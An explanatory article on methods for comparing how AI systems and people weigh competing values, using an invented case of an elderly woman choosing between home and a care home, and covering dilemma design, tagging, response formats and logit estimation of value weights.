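# Measuring whether an AI system weighs competing values as people do

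## What is compared when a model's values are compared with people's

AI systems built on large language models now advise people on health, work and family, and much of that advice involves choosing between things people care about. A system can get every relevant fact right and still give advice most people would reject, because it gives too much or too little weight to safety, for example. To check for this, evaluators present the same hard choices to the system and to people and compare the results. They could compare several things, and a system can match people on one but not on another.

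In an invented case, Mrs Hale is 83 and lives alone. She fell twice last winter, and her doctor expects her to fall again. Her daughter has found her a room in a care home with staff on hand day and night, but Mrs Hale wants to stay where she is. She asks a health chatbot what she should do, and it must advise her either to stay or to move.

In this field, a value is something people think is worth protecting or promoting. Mrs Hale's situation involves her autonomy, meaning her freedom to decide how she lives, and her wellbeing, meaning her health and safety. It is a value conflict because every available option serves one value at the expense of another. Medical ethics does not settle which should take priority. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that its most widely used framework names four values (autonomy, acting in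 the patient's best interest, avoiding harm, and justice) and deliberately leaves them unranked. Since there is no agreed answer to score against, evaluators compare the model with a body of human judgements. Those judgements, in whatever form they are summarised, are the reference standard.

### Answers, weights and reasons

Suppose two experienced nurses, Dana and Lewis, also advise Mrs Hale, and both tell her to stay. To understand why each nurse gave that answer, an evaluator needs value-difference scores and the nurse's weights. A value-difference score is a rough measure, for one case and one value, of how much better the first option (staying) serves that value than the second (moving), here on a scale from −2 to +2. A weight is a number, inferred from choices, for how much a value counts in a decision. The evaluator multiplies each score by the weight for that value and adds the results.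 A positive total favours staying, and a negative one favours moving.

| Case | Autonomy score | Wellbeing score | Dana (autonomy 1.5, wellbeing 1) | Lewis (autonomy 1, wellbeing 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hale as described | +2 | −1 | 3 − 1 = +2, stay | 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, stay |
| The same, but she has also lain on the floor overnight, unable to get up | +2 | −2 | 3 − 2 = +1, stay | 2 − 3 = −1, move |

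Dana and Lewis agree about the first case but disagree about the second because their exchange rates differ. An exchange rate is the ratio of two weights, and it gives the most of one value that a decision-maker would give up for a unit of the other. Dana would give up as much as 1.5 units of wellbeing for a unit of autonomy, and Lewis only two thirds of a unit. The first case shows an evaluator only that both rates are above one half. The second separates them because it requires giving up one unit of wellbeing for each unit of autonomy. An evaluator can therefore learn very little about weights from a single answer, but a good deal from a set of well-chosen cases.

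Differences like this exist in real clinics. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists who assess whether patients can make their own decisions, one psychiatrist reported finding patients capable more readily than many colleagues did, and gave this reason: "I personally value autonomy as an ethical principle possibly more than my colleagues."

A model can match people's answers by giving the answer most people give, or by splitting its answers in the same proportions as people do. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares 23 leading models with well over a thousand people per scenario. On the scenarios where the models sided with the human majority, that majority was between 52% and 74% of the people who answered consistently, while the models gave the majority's answer 87% to 99% of the time. If 60% of nurses would tell Mrs Hale to stay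 and the assistant tells everyone in her position to stay, it matches the majority's answer but doesn't reflect how divided the nurses are.

People can also give the same advice for different reasons. Dana might tell Mrs Hale to stay because it is her home and her decision. Lewis might give the same advice but argue from wellbeing, saying that she will keep more active in a house she knows. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated decisions from reasons in an experiment with 121 participants. Each participant filled in a 21-item values questionnaire and then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's scores favoured and argued from the participant's higher-scoring value. Another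 recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the participant's higher-scoring value but recommended the opposite option.

Participants choosing whom to ask for advice picked this last adviser most often, in 40% of selections, 8.3 percentage points more than the adviser that matched them on both counts. When they considered handing over new tasks, their preference shifted towards the fully matching adviser. The share who wanted none of the three rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting an adviser act on their behalf. People therefore seem to care about reasons separately from conclusions, but how much is harder to say, because Park and colleagues derived the "matching" option from the questionnaire and did not treat it as a prediction of what the participant would do. Some participants may have liked the dissenting adviser simply because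 they agreed with its recommendation.

The reasons a model gives are also a poor guide to how it weighs values. Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM, a set of clinical dilemmas with a method for inferring weights from decisions, and gave each dilemma to twelve models ten times each. On average, the written answers mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally. Yet eleven of the models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. An assistant can discuss Mrs Hale's independence fairly in every reply and still recommend the care home each time.

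### Stated and revealed priorities

Evaluators mostly work with revealed priorities, the ones that choices imply, rather than stated priorities, which come from answers to direct questions about what matters. Asking would be quicker, but stated and revealed priorities often differ.

Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested this on people. She had 94 psychology students compare six principles of medical ethics in pairs, stated abstractly, and computed each student's weights from the comparisons. Avoiding harm had the highest average weight, 0.25 out of a total of 1, against 0.12 to 0.16 for the others. The students also judged four medical cases, including a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses. The abstract weights did not predict these judgements; none of the correlations, which ran from −0.17 to 0.12, was significant. Noise may partly explain this, because the study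 was small and the students' pairwise comparisons were far less consistent than the method's usual threshold allows. The participants were also not clinicians.

The evidence that physicians' decisions diverge from their stated priorities is less direct than its reputation suggests. Chandak and colleagues make this claim, citing a 2015 survey by Hermann and colleagues. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* reports that the survey asked physicians to assess the decision-making capacity of patients who declined life-saving chemotherapy and preferred assisted suicide. The physicians' assessments varied widely. About 26% said that their own values influenced such assessments "rather much" or "very much", and 22% said that their values had no effect. This is good evidence that personal values influence what look like clinical findings. A direct test would have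 to compare the weights each physician professes with the weights in that physician's decisions, which the survey did not do.

Research on language models has borrowed the term "value–action gap" from environmental and social psychology to describe a mismatch between stated values and chosen actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini, asked about social power in the setting of health in Nigeria, disagreed with the value and then selected an action that expressed it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) extends the comparison to humans, with both people and models filling in a standard values questionnaire and then choosing among actions in everyday scenarios.

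*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) measures the gap between the values a model says it should encourage and those it encourages in free-form advice. For each scenario, a model first marked ten basic values as ones to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally when advising the person. The same model then wrote its advice, and a second model labelled which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. Agreement between the two sets of labels was scored from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. Across four models and 500 scenarios, the scores fell between 0.44 and 0.48, while random labels would score about 0.30. Asking the model to reason in steps before replying lowered the score for three of the four models (GPT-4o went from 0.45 to 0.42) and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

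Those figures probably overstate the contradiction. Rakshit and colleagues counted any value the advice didn't address as neutral, so a model that endorsed seven values but had room to address only three in its advice scored lower for omitting the other four. The labelling model also agreed only moderately well with human annotators (a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.62). Two of the four systems were small open models, so the strongest current models may not show a gap of the same size.

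The gap between a model's values in the abstract and in concrete dilemmas also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked sixteen values for each of 24 models twice, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in concrete dilemmas, and correlated the two rankings. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal" or "it depends" and the ranking used only the comparisons on which the model took a side. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because they rarely took a side and so left few choices from which to rank their values.

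Stated priorities are still a poor measure of what an adviser does. Mrs Hale receives a recommendation and will live with its consequences, whatever the assistant would have said in a survey. Weights can also be inferred from behaviour other than a choice between two recommendations. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred them from word choices: someone who has baked a bad cake asks how it tasted, and the speaker picks one of eight phrases. From many such choices, a mathematical model of polite speech estimates how much the speaker cares about being informative, being kind, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to choose something like "not amazing". When language models were given the same goals as instructions,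 the weights estimated for them shifted in consistent directions, but more sharply than people's did.

### Describing judgements and endorsing them

An evaluator who reports that a model's values match people's is making a descriptive claim, not a claim about what is right. Even if every nurse would advise Mrs Hale to stay, it would not follow that she ought to stay. Readers can easily mistake the first kind of claim for the second when the evaluator calls the model "aligned".

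The choice of people matters for the same reason. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus*, an article on end-of-life decisions, opposes the rule that doctors may limit treatment only when the professionals agree. It argues that professionals who share an understanding of the facts may still apply different values, and that requiring consensus leaves patients only the options that fit the professionals' shared values. A reference standard drawn entirely from clinicians would similarly carry their values into the assistant's score. Nurses, people in their eighties and the daughters of people that age might each weigh Mrs Hale's independence differently.

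The comparison also depends on whether people report what they would advise or what they think an adviser ought to say. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes collecting both descriptive and normative decisions in medicine, from lay people as well as professionals. Asking both questions at least keeps the two kinds of judgement from being combined into one number. Measurement alone cannot settle whether either should bind a model.

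### Where the methods come from

Researchers were inferring what people care about from their choices long before language models existed. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a worth to the chooser plus a random element, so people choose less predictably the closer two options are in worth. Economists later built this idea into random utility theory. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying preferences through choices, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave a simple formula for paired comparisons of the kind Thurstone described.

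Market researchers and health economists turned such theory into surveys. In conjoint analysis, respondents judge products or treatments that differ on several attributes, and the analyst works out how much each attribute influenced their judgments. A discrete choice experiment does this by having respondents choose repeatedly between described alternatives. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, later applied conjoint analysis to machine ethics.

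In medicine, the standard gamble measures how much a person values a state of health. The person chooses between living in that state for certain and a gamble between full health and death. The odds at which the two options seem equally good give the value of that state. If Mrs Hale would accept a risk of death of up to 10% to exchange life in the care home for full health, that life has a utility of 0.9 for her. Judgement analysis estimates how much importance clinicians give to each piece of information, based on their decisions about identical written cases. *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* gives a diagnostic example in which the chest x-ray received 43 of 100 points of importance among junior doctors and 26 among consultants.

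In a related use of preference data, Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 how to train an AI system on people's choices between pairs of its outputs. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, distinguish training, which uses human preferences to change a model, from the work of an evaluator, who holds the trained model fixed and infers its preferences from its responses. The older mathematics of utility carries over well to language models, which compute a numerical score for each possible next word or word fragment. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the difference between the scores of two answers as the counterpart of a difference in utility.

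### The order of the work

Evaluators first write dilemmas like Mrs Hale's, varied enough to distinguish Dana from Lewis, and score how each option affects each value. They then present the dilemmas to a panel whose judgements will form the reference standard, and estimate weights from the panel's choices. Later they show the same people some of the cases again, because the answers of a person who reverses half of them within a month are little use as a standard. They also measure how much the panel members disagree with one another.

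Once they have those two figures, they can decide how to turn many people's answers into one reference standard. This might be the majority answer for each case, the proportions in which the panel split, or the spread of individual weights. Next they put the same dilemmas to the model repeatedly, varying the wording and order. They compare its answers with the panel's case by case, and then its weights with the panel's weights. Finally, they judge how far a match on those cases, with that panel, supports claims about the advice the assistant will give to the next person in Mrs Hale's position.

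## Writing the dilemmas and asking people

Before writing a second dilemma like Mrs Hale's, an evaluator has to decide which values the dilemmas will cover. Research on aligning AI systems with human values often skips this step. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that 79% of the papers it surveyed neither defined nor described "values", although 90% treated values as measurable.

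### Choosing the values

Many evaluators take a short list of values from an existing theory, such as the four principles of medical ethics. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, including self-direction, security and conformity. Moral foundations theory, also from psychology, traces moral judgements to a few concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Of the six datasets that *VALUEFLOW* (2026) compares, three use moral foundations and two use Schwartz's values. The sixth, Sorensen and colleagues' ValuePrism (unrelated to the clinical VALUEPRISM), uses a looser scheme of values, rights and duties. It is much larger, with 218,000 entries covering 30,000 distinct texts.

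A short list of values makes weights easier to estimate. Four values can conflict in only six pairs, so fifty cases can test each pair several times. Researchers can also compare results across studies that use the same list. The drawback is that the list may leave out something people care about. Lewis might advise Mrs Hale to move because her daughter is worn out with worry. If the list contains only Mrs Hale's autonomy and her wellbeing, the evaluator will count his answer as a vote for her wellbeing, even though he was thinking of her daughter's.

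A longer list of values captures more of what people mean. Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *D2VBench*, drew up 158 value concepts by hand and arranged them in a four-level tree, from broad categories such as social order down to specific norms. Each concept has a practical description. The one for "personal safety", for example, includes a rule against threatening others. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and asked them everyday questions whose answers depend on values. For each question, participants picked the relevant values from a prepared list, added any that were missing, and ranked them.

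A long list of values makes their weights harder to estimate. There are 12,403 possible pairs among 158 values, more than the 10,000 dilemmas in D2VBench. An additive model like the one for Dana and Lewis doesn't need a case for every pair, but each value must appear in a good number of cases and against different values. Long lists also contain many near-synonyms, so researchers usually shorten them. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model match each freely worded value to the closest of 301 listed ones. Yao and colleagues used a language model to map their participants' chosen values onto Schwartz's ten. If a respondent writes that Mrs Hale should be able to "die in her own bed", the model's match determines whether that counts as autonomy, comfort or dignity.

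A short list of values is more practical for estimating weights, provided the evaluator first asks some people an open question about what is at stake and checks how many of their answers fit the list.

Whichever list of values is used, people's general ranking of those values is a poor guide to particular cases, as it was for Page's students. Yao and colleagues also gave their participants Schwartz's questionnaire and checked whether it ordered pairs of values the same way as each participant's own rankings for specific questions. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Mapping errors by the language model would pull that figure towards 50%, so the true link may be somewhat stronger.

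The order of the values also changed with the topic. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity received more emphasis than self-direction on questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but self-direction received much more on personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). An evaluator who wants to know how people weigh an older person's independence should therefore write cases about older people's lives rather than reuse weights measured on another topic.

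### Writing cases that force a trade-off

VALUEPRISM's fifty clinical dilemmas are a useful example to follow because Chandak and colleagues documented how they wrote the dilemmas, including what they discarded. The researchers started from patient cases in the medical literature. GPT-5.2 then wrote new cases that kept the same conflicts but changed the circumstances, and a filter removed drafts too similar to cases already accepted.

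GPT-5.2 then reviewed each draft as a clinician, an ethicist, a medical editor and a decision scientist. Both options had to be legally defensible, with no obvious compromise between them, and the case had to explain why the decision could not wait. In early prompts, Chandak and colleagues told the model to act on every criticism, and it rewrote the cases until the realistic clinical detail was gone. In later prompts, they told it to treat the criticisms as optional and to change as little as possible.

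Mrs Hale's case would fail this review as it stands, because she could wear an alarm, pay for a carer or try the care home for a month. An evaluator would have to add that she has already tried an alarm and a carer, and that the home will give the room to someone else on Friday. These details make the case more artificial, but without them respondents will choose a compromise and reveal little about how they weigh the values. A separate test would have to check whether their answers still hold when a third option is available.

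#### The tags

Next, each option receives a tag for each value: promotes, violates or neutral. For example, an option promotes autonomy if it upholds the patient's right to make informed decisions about their own care. It violates autonomy if it overrides or disregards what the patient wants, and it is neutral if it doesn't meaningfully affect the patient's autonomy. The tags count as +1, −1 and 0 respectively. For each value, the value-difference score is the first option's tag minus the second's.

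For Mrs Hale, staying promotes autonomy and moving violates it, so the autonomy score is 1 − (−1) = +2. Staying is neutral for her wellbeing and moving promotes it, which gives 0 − 1 = −1. After her night on the floor, an annotator might decide that staying now violates her wellbeing, and the score becomes −1 − 1 = −2. That is the case that separated Dana from Lewis. (VALUEPRISM itself divides wellbeing into two principles, doing good and avoiding harm.)

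A program then rejects any case whose tags break one of four rules. Chandak and colleagues added each rule after the language model produced a particular kind of unusable case. The examples here are invented.

| Rule | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The two options may not both promote, or both violate, the same value. | Mrs Hale must enter one of two care homes and has refused both. Either choice violates her autonomy, so the choice cannot show how much autonomy counts. |
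| At least two values must be at stake. | A nurse decides whether to let Mrs Hale pick the colour of her walking frame. Only autonomy is at stake. |
| The options must be in tension: each promotes a different value, each violates a different value, or one promotes a value that the other violates. | Mrs Hale can join a balance class that she likes and that would steady her, or carry on as before. The class promotes both values, and carrying on is neutral for both. |
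| Neither option may be better all round. | Mrs Hale can have the grab rails she asked for, or move against her will to a home where residents fall more often. The rails promote both values and the move violates both. |

Together, the rules guarantee that each case has at least one positive and one negative value-difference score. Both are needed to learn anything about an exchange rate from a choice.

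The rules also exclude some genuine trade-offs. The fourth bars any case in which one option promotes one value and violates another while the alternative only violates. Suppose an annotator decides that staying promotes Mrs Hale's autonomy but violates her wellbeing, and that moving violates her autonomy but is neutral for her wellbeing. The scores are still +2 and −1, yet the program would reject the case. Losing a few good cases matters little, since a language model can write more. The greater problem is that rejection here depends on whether the annotator counts the falls as a harm of staying or their prevention as a benefit of moving, and reasonable annotators could disagree.

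#### What the physicians changed

Physicians had time to review 110 of the 287 cases that passed the automated steps. One physician could approve, edit or reject a case. A second physician, who could not see the first one's edits or decision, then approved or rejected it. The physicians rejected 60 of the 110. In some of the rejected cases, the decision depended on medical evidence and not on values. In others, who had the authority to decide settled the matter, as it might if Mrs Hale had advanced dementia and her daughter held legal power over her care. Other cases were contrived or involved a conflict that didn't fit the four principles.

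Physicians edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, typically changing 42% of the words in an edited case description, and corrected the tags in 18. So they kept at most 26 of the 110 drafts as the language model had written them. If evaluators generate dilemmas automatically and skip this review, many of their cases will probably measure something other than values.

Eight physicians later tagged the fifty cases again without seeing the original tags, with two or three physicians rating each case. On average, two physicians rating the same case gave the same tag 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.527. The new tags matched the originals 70% of the time. These eight physicians had helped to write or approve the benchmark, so physicians new to it would probably agree less.

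The physicians disagreed mostly about whether an option affected a value at all. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought it did and another thought it was neutral. Only 17% were between "promotes" and "violates". People can therefore disagree about which values a case involves before they consider what to do. Chandak and colleagues had tried to prevent this. One of the ethicist's criteria was that a conflict should not invite subjective interpretation, but the criterion was applied by GPT-5.2.

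These disagreements matter because the tags determine what a choice implies. Lewis advises that Mrs Hale should move after her night on the floor. If staying scores +2 on autonomy and −2 on wellbeing compared with moving, his advice correctly implies that he gives wellbeing more weight than autonomy. If an annotator had tagged staying as neutral for her wellbeing, the scores would be +2 and −1, and the same advice would wrongly imply that he gives wellbeing more than twice the weight of autonomy, when his actual ratio is 1.5.

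VALUEPRISM hides the tags from the people and models making the decisions, so that they respond to the case itself. A respondent may therefore be weighing a value that the tags leave out. An evaluator could ask panel members to tag each case themselves after answering it, and estimate each person's weights from their own tags. This would be slow, with eight tags per case for four values, and some people would choose tags that justify the answer they had just given.

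#### Less tidy cases

Hao and colleagues deliberately wrote messier dilemmas. In one, a third-generation pesticide dealer faces a ban on the highly toxic products that support his family. Villagers have fallen ill from polluted water, but farmers refuse the alternatives, his father accuses him of betrayal, and his competitors threaten a boycott. Annotators added plausible reasons for acting badly. Each dilemma has four possible actions, which can include compromise or doing nothing.

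This is closer to how people encounter value conflicts, but it is much harder to turn into weights because the dealer's livelihood, his father's approval and the villagers' health all change at once. The benchmark scores a model on how many of the considerations listed by annotators appear in its answer, which measures the breadth of its reasoning more than its priorities.

The choice of situations affects the result too. Yao and colleagues had participants select questions they rated as important to their culture, distinctive of it, and realistic. Participants from all four countries often chose questions about family, education and work. Singaporeans chose questions about religion more often than the others, at 2.07 percentage points above the four-country average. If care-home managers wrote all the dilemmas for Mrs Hale's assistant, they might miss conflicts that matter more to people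 who live alone.

### Asking for an answer

VALUEPRISM uses forced choice, in which the respondent must pick one of two options. This makes answers easy to compare but doesn't show how strongly the respondent prefers the chosen option. In the first case, Dana favoured staying far more strongly than Lewis did, yet their answers are identical. The evaluator has to infer strength of preference from answers to many cases or from how a large group divides.

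Forced choice also makes people pick an answer when they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and that results shift sharply when a survey offers "I don't know". A real adviser could also ask Mrs Hale more questions or negotiate with her daughter, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a binary choice doesn't capture these options.

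Ranking collects more information per task, because someone who ranks four possible replies to Mrs Hale has compared six pairs. But the ranking doesn't show whether the top two replies were almost tied or far apart, and the respondent has to read all four carefully.

Ratings are meant to measure strength directly, but people use rating scales differently and many rate everything highly. The problem appears in PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023 (separate from both VALUEPRISM and ValuePrism). Before talking to several language models, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much various qualities of an AI response mattered to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed data from 1,396 participants in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and reported averages of 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factual accuracy and 86.8 for fluency. Thirty-three people gave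 the same score to all seven qualities in the analysis. If a respondent rates both Mrs Hale's independence and her safety 95 out of 100, researchers can't tell from the ratings which one the respondent thinks should give way.

People tend to agree more when they choose between pairs than when they score each item. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts judged sets of 50 paintings by picking between pairs and by scoring each painting from 1 to 5. They agreed more closely when picking between pairs, on all four measures of agreement. But pairwise choices produce a scale with arbitrary units, so a gap between two landscapes cannot be compared with a gap between two portraits. The agreement result may not carry over from paintings to values, but the limitation on comparing gaps is mathematical and applies to both.

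The question format can reverse people's answers. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, psychologists have known since 1971 that people may choose one option and then rate the rejected one higher. An evaluator who collects ratings from people and choices from a model could mistake this effect for a difference in values.

Respondents can also divide a fixed number of points. If Dana divides 100 points between autonomy and wellbeing, she should give autonomy 60 and wellbeing 40, which reproduces her exchange rate of 1.5. Lewis should do the opposite. Respondents can't rate everything as important, because giving more points to one value leaves fewer for the other. But these are stated weights, with the weakness already described. Dividing the points between staying and moving partly avoids that weakness, since it measures how strongly someone favours an option in one case without asking them to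 explain how they weigh values. However, undecided respondents can split the points evenly and give no verdict.

Asking respondents to write criteria for a good answer reveals the most about their reasons but takes the most work. Yao and colleagues had participants rank the relevant values and then write the answer they thought best. A language model rated 95.3% of the answers as fitting the chosen values, but only about 35% as clearly following the ranking. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, 84.5% still fitted. The order of someone's values therefore seems to limit their answer only slightly, since many answers are compatible with either order.

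For Mrs Hale's assistant, the evaluator could give respondents forced choices on tagged cases and have them quickly rate how close each decision was. This would probably give the most information about weights for the time it takes. The evaluator could also ask for written reasons on a few cases to check that respondents were weighing the values in the tags.

### Learning values from rankings of AI responses

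AI companies already collect many human judgements of model responses, and evaluators would like to infer people's values from them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged responses to prompts on contentious subjects. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, scored some prewritten criteria and could add their own. A language model wrote three of the responses to express different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the other.

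OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence of shared values than it sounds, because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI thinks probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Participants also judged behaviour in isolation. They could approve of erotic content, for instance, without considering children's safety, so their rankings don't show how much of one value they would give up for another.

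#### Values, style and accuracy

A ranking of whole responses is also hard to interpret because the responses differ in several ways. One of OpenAI's prompts asked whether people should stop eating beef. One response summarised the considerations and left the decision to the reader, while the other three argued for personal freedom, food traditions and animals respectively. A participant who ranked the summary first liked that it left the choice to each individual, and another who did so found it better written than the runner-up. With only the rankings, a researcher would have counted both as support for the same thing.

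In PRISM, participants rated responses from several language models to the same message and then wrote comments. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the comments from conversations about values or controversial subjects. Participants gave agreement with their values as a reason for preferring a response in only 11.4% of these comments, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness, 29.5% for factual accuracy and 17.4% for fluency. Even in the quarter of comparisons where the two responses differed most in the values they expressed, just 10.4% of comments mentioned values.

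That probably understates how much values mattered, because people don't always volunteer such a reason. When PRISM asked participants directly how much a response's fit with their values had affected their choice, the average was 67 out of 100, according to Chen and colleagues, compared with 82.6 for helpfulness and 79.4 for accuracy. Values seem to influence which response people choose, though less than its general quality does.

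Some influences went unmentioned in the survey. Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and the wording of refusals were related to ratings at least as strongly as their text-based measures of the qualities participants said they cared about. These are correlations, and longer responses may also be more useful. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing language models, reports the same difficulty in separating style from genuine preference and adds that some users may vote without reading both responses carefully.

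More precise instructions help only if people understand them in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another supportive and another practical. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) finds no consistent agreement on whether a response to a question about values should present several views or take a position. If a panel prefers the reply that tells Mrs Hale "only you can decide", the evaluator cannot tell whether its members value her autonomy, liked the reply's modest tone, or noticed that the other reply misstated the risk of falling.

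#### Written criteria

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers tried to separate these influences by using criteria that participants had scored and written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that pairs each prompt with what people wanted a response to do or avoid. Participants rated six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria, which nobody else rated. Language models then filtered out unusable prompts and criteria, leaving 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

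The full version keeps all of these, including those that contradict one another. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context. The core version merges similar criteria and keeps up to four compatible, high-scoring ones. For the Senegal question, it includes neither of these two criteria. An evaluator studying value conflicts should start from the full version, because the core version removes much of the conflict and, as Hitzig and colleagues say, often reflects the dominant views among participants.

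The core version scores a new response by the share of the criteria that the response meets. In the full version, each criterion the response meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that sixteen people rated +5 on average adds 5 × 2 = 10, and so does one that a single person wrote and rated +10. This keeps unusual views from disappearing, but one enthusiastic participant can count for as much as sixteen moderate ones.

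Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 raters, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Everyone ranked three responses: the original favourite and two versions of it that a language model had rewritten, one to meet more of the criteria and one only to be clearer and more helpful. When two responses had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

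A natural comparison for the win rates is how often the raters agreed with one another. Hitzig and colleagues plot this agreement rate as a dotted line on the win-rate chart but don't give the number in the text. It must be well below 100% on prompts like these, which limits how well any score could do. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one of two responses. Two raters picked at random then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a score that always ranks the more popular response higher matches the preference of 70% of raters. A win rate a little over 60% could therefore be fairly good or mediocre, depending on how divided the raters were.

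The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, since it averages out individual differences. They put pairs of responses in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time for the full version and 76% for the core version, or about 2.3 of the three comparisons per prompt. For the four original responses, the figures were 61% and 58%. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the responses differed. But the lower figures may be more relevant to value conflicts, because the original responses expressed different opinions, while the later ones were all versions of the same favourite.

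Written criteria partly solve the problem with rankings. For a prompt about universal basic income, the core criteria include citing evidence from real trials and not implying that poorer people are lazy. An evaluator can see that only the second is mainly about values, set the first aside, and check whether the order of the responses changes. Participants still can't list influences they haven't noticed, such as a response's length, and the ready-made criteria may have led them to concerns they would not have raised themselves.

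Rating criteria one at a time also doesn't force anyone to choose between them. A panel might give +9 to both "respect Mrs Hale's wish to stay at home" and "be honest with her about the danger of another fall". A good reply can do both, so the ratings don't show how people trade off autonomy against wellbeing. To find that out, the evaluator has to ask which value should take priority when the assistant can recommend only staying or moving.

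## Estimating weights from choices

Suppose a hundred nurses answer two new versions of Mrs Hale's case. In both, she would rather stay at home but would move without protest, so staying promotes her autonomy, moving is neutral for it, and the autonomy score is +1. In the milder version, staying rather than moving lowers her wellbeing by 1 unit, and 70% of the nurses tell her to stay. In the harsher version, which adds her night on the floor, staying lowers her wellbeing by 2 units, and 45% tell her to stay.

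The earlier totals for Dana and Lewis can't account for these percentages. A positive total meant "stay" and a negative one meant "move", so a hundred nurses with the same weights would all give the same answer. An evaluator needs a rule that turns a total into a probability.

### The logit model

The usual rule builds on Thurstone's idea that an option's worth has a fixed part and a random part. The fixed part comes from the option's tags and the nurse's weights. The random part covers everything else that might sway her, such as a similar patient she saw last week. She tells Mrs Hale to stay if staying has the greater total worth:

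(sum of weight × value-difference score) + (difference between the random parts) > 0

Call the sum S. The further S is from zero, the less often the random parts overturn it. If the random parts are independent and follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing the first option is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

The odds of choosing that option, P / (1 − P), then equal e^S. Taking logarithms gives

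ln(P / (1 − P)) = S = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

where each w is a weight and each Δ is the value-difference score for the same value. This is the logit model: the log-odds of choosing option 1 equal the sum of each weight times its value-difference score. A sum of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing option 1, a sum of 1 means 73%, and a sum of 2 means 88%. Dana's total for the original case was +2, so she would say "stay" 88% of the time. Lewis, at +0.5, would say it 62% of the time.

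Chandak and colleagues fit this equation with four weights, one for each principle of medical ethics. They leave out a constant term, which would represent a general pull towards option 1, because they randomised the order of the options. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fit the same kind of equation to each person's choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their eight features include the years of life a transplant would add and the time each patient has waited. They also use S to measure how hard a comparison is for a particular person, with values closer to zero indicating a harder choice.

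For the nurses, 70% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, and 45% to ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. That gives two equations:

autonomy weight − wellbeing weight = 0.85

autonomy weight − 2 × wellbeing weight = −0.20

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives a wellbeing weight of 1.05, so the autonomy weight is 1.90. The exchange rate is 1.90 / 1.05 = 1.81. The nurses would split evenly if staying meant losing 1.81 units of wellbeing for each unit of autonomy. This fits the raw answers, since most favoured staying when it meant losing 1 unit of wellbeing and slightly fewer than half did when it meant losing 2.

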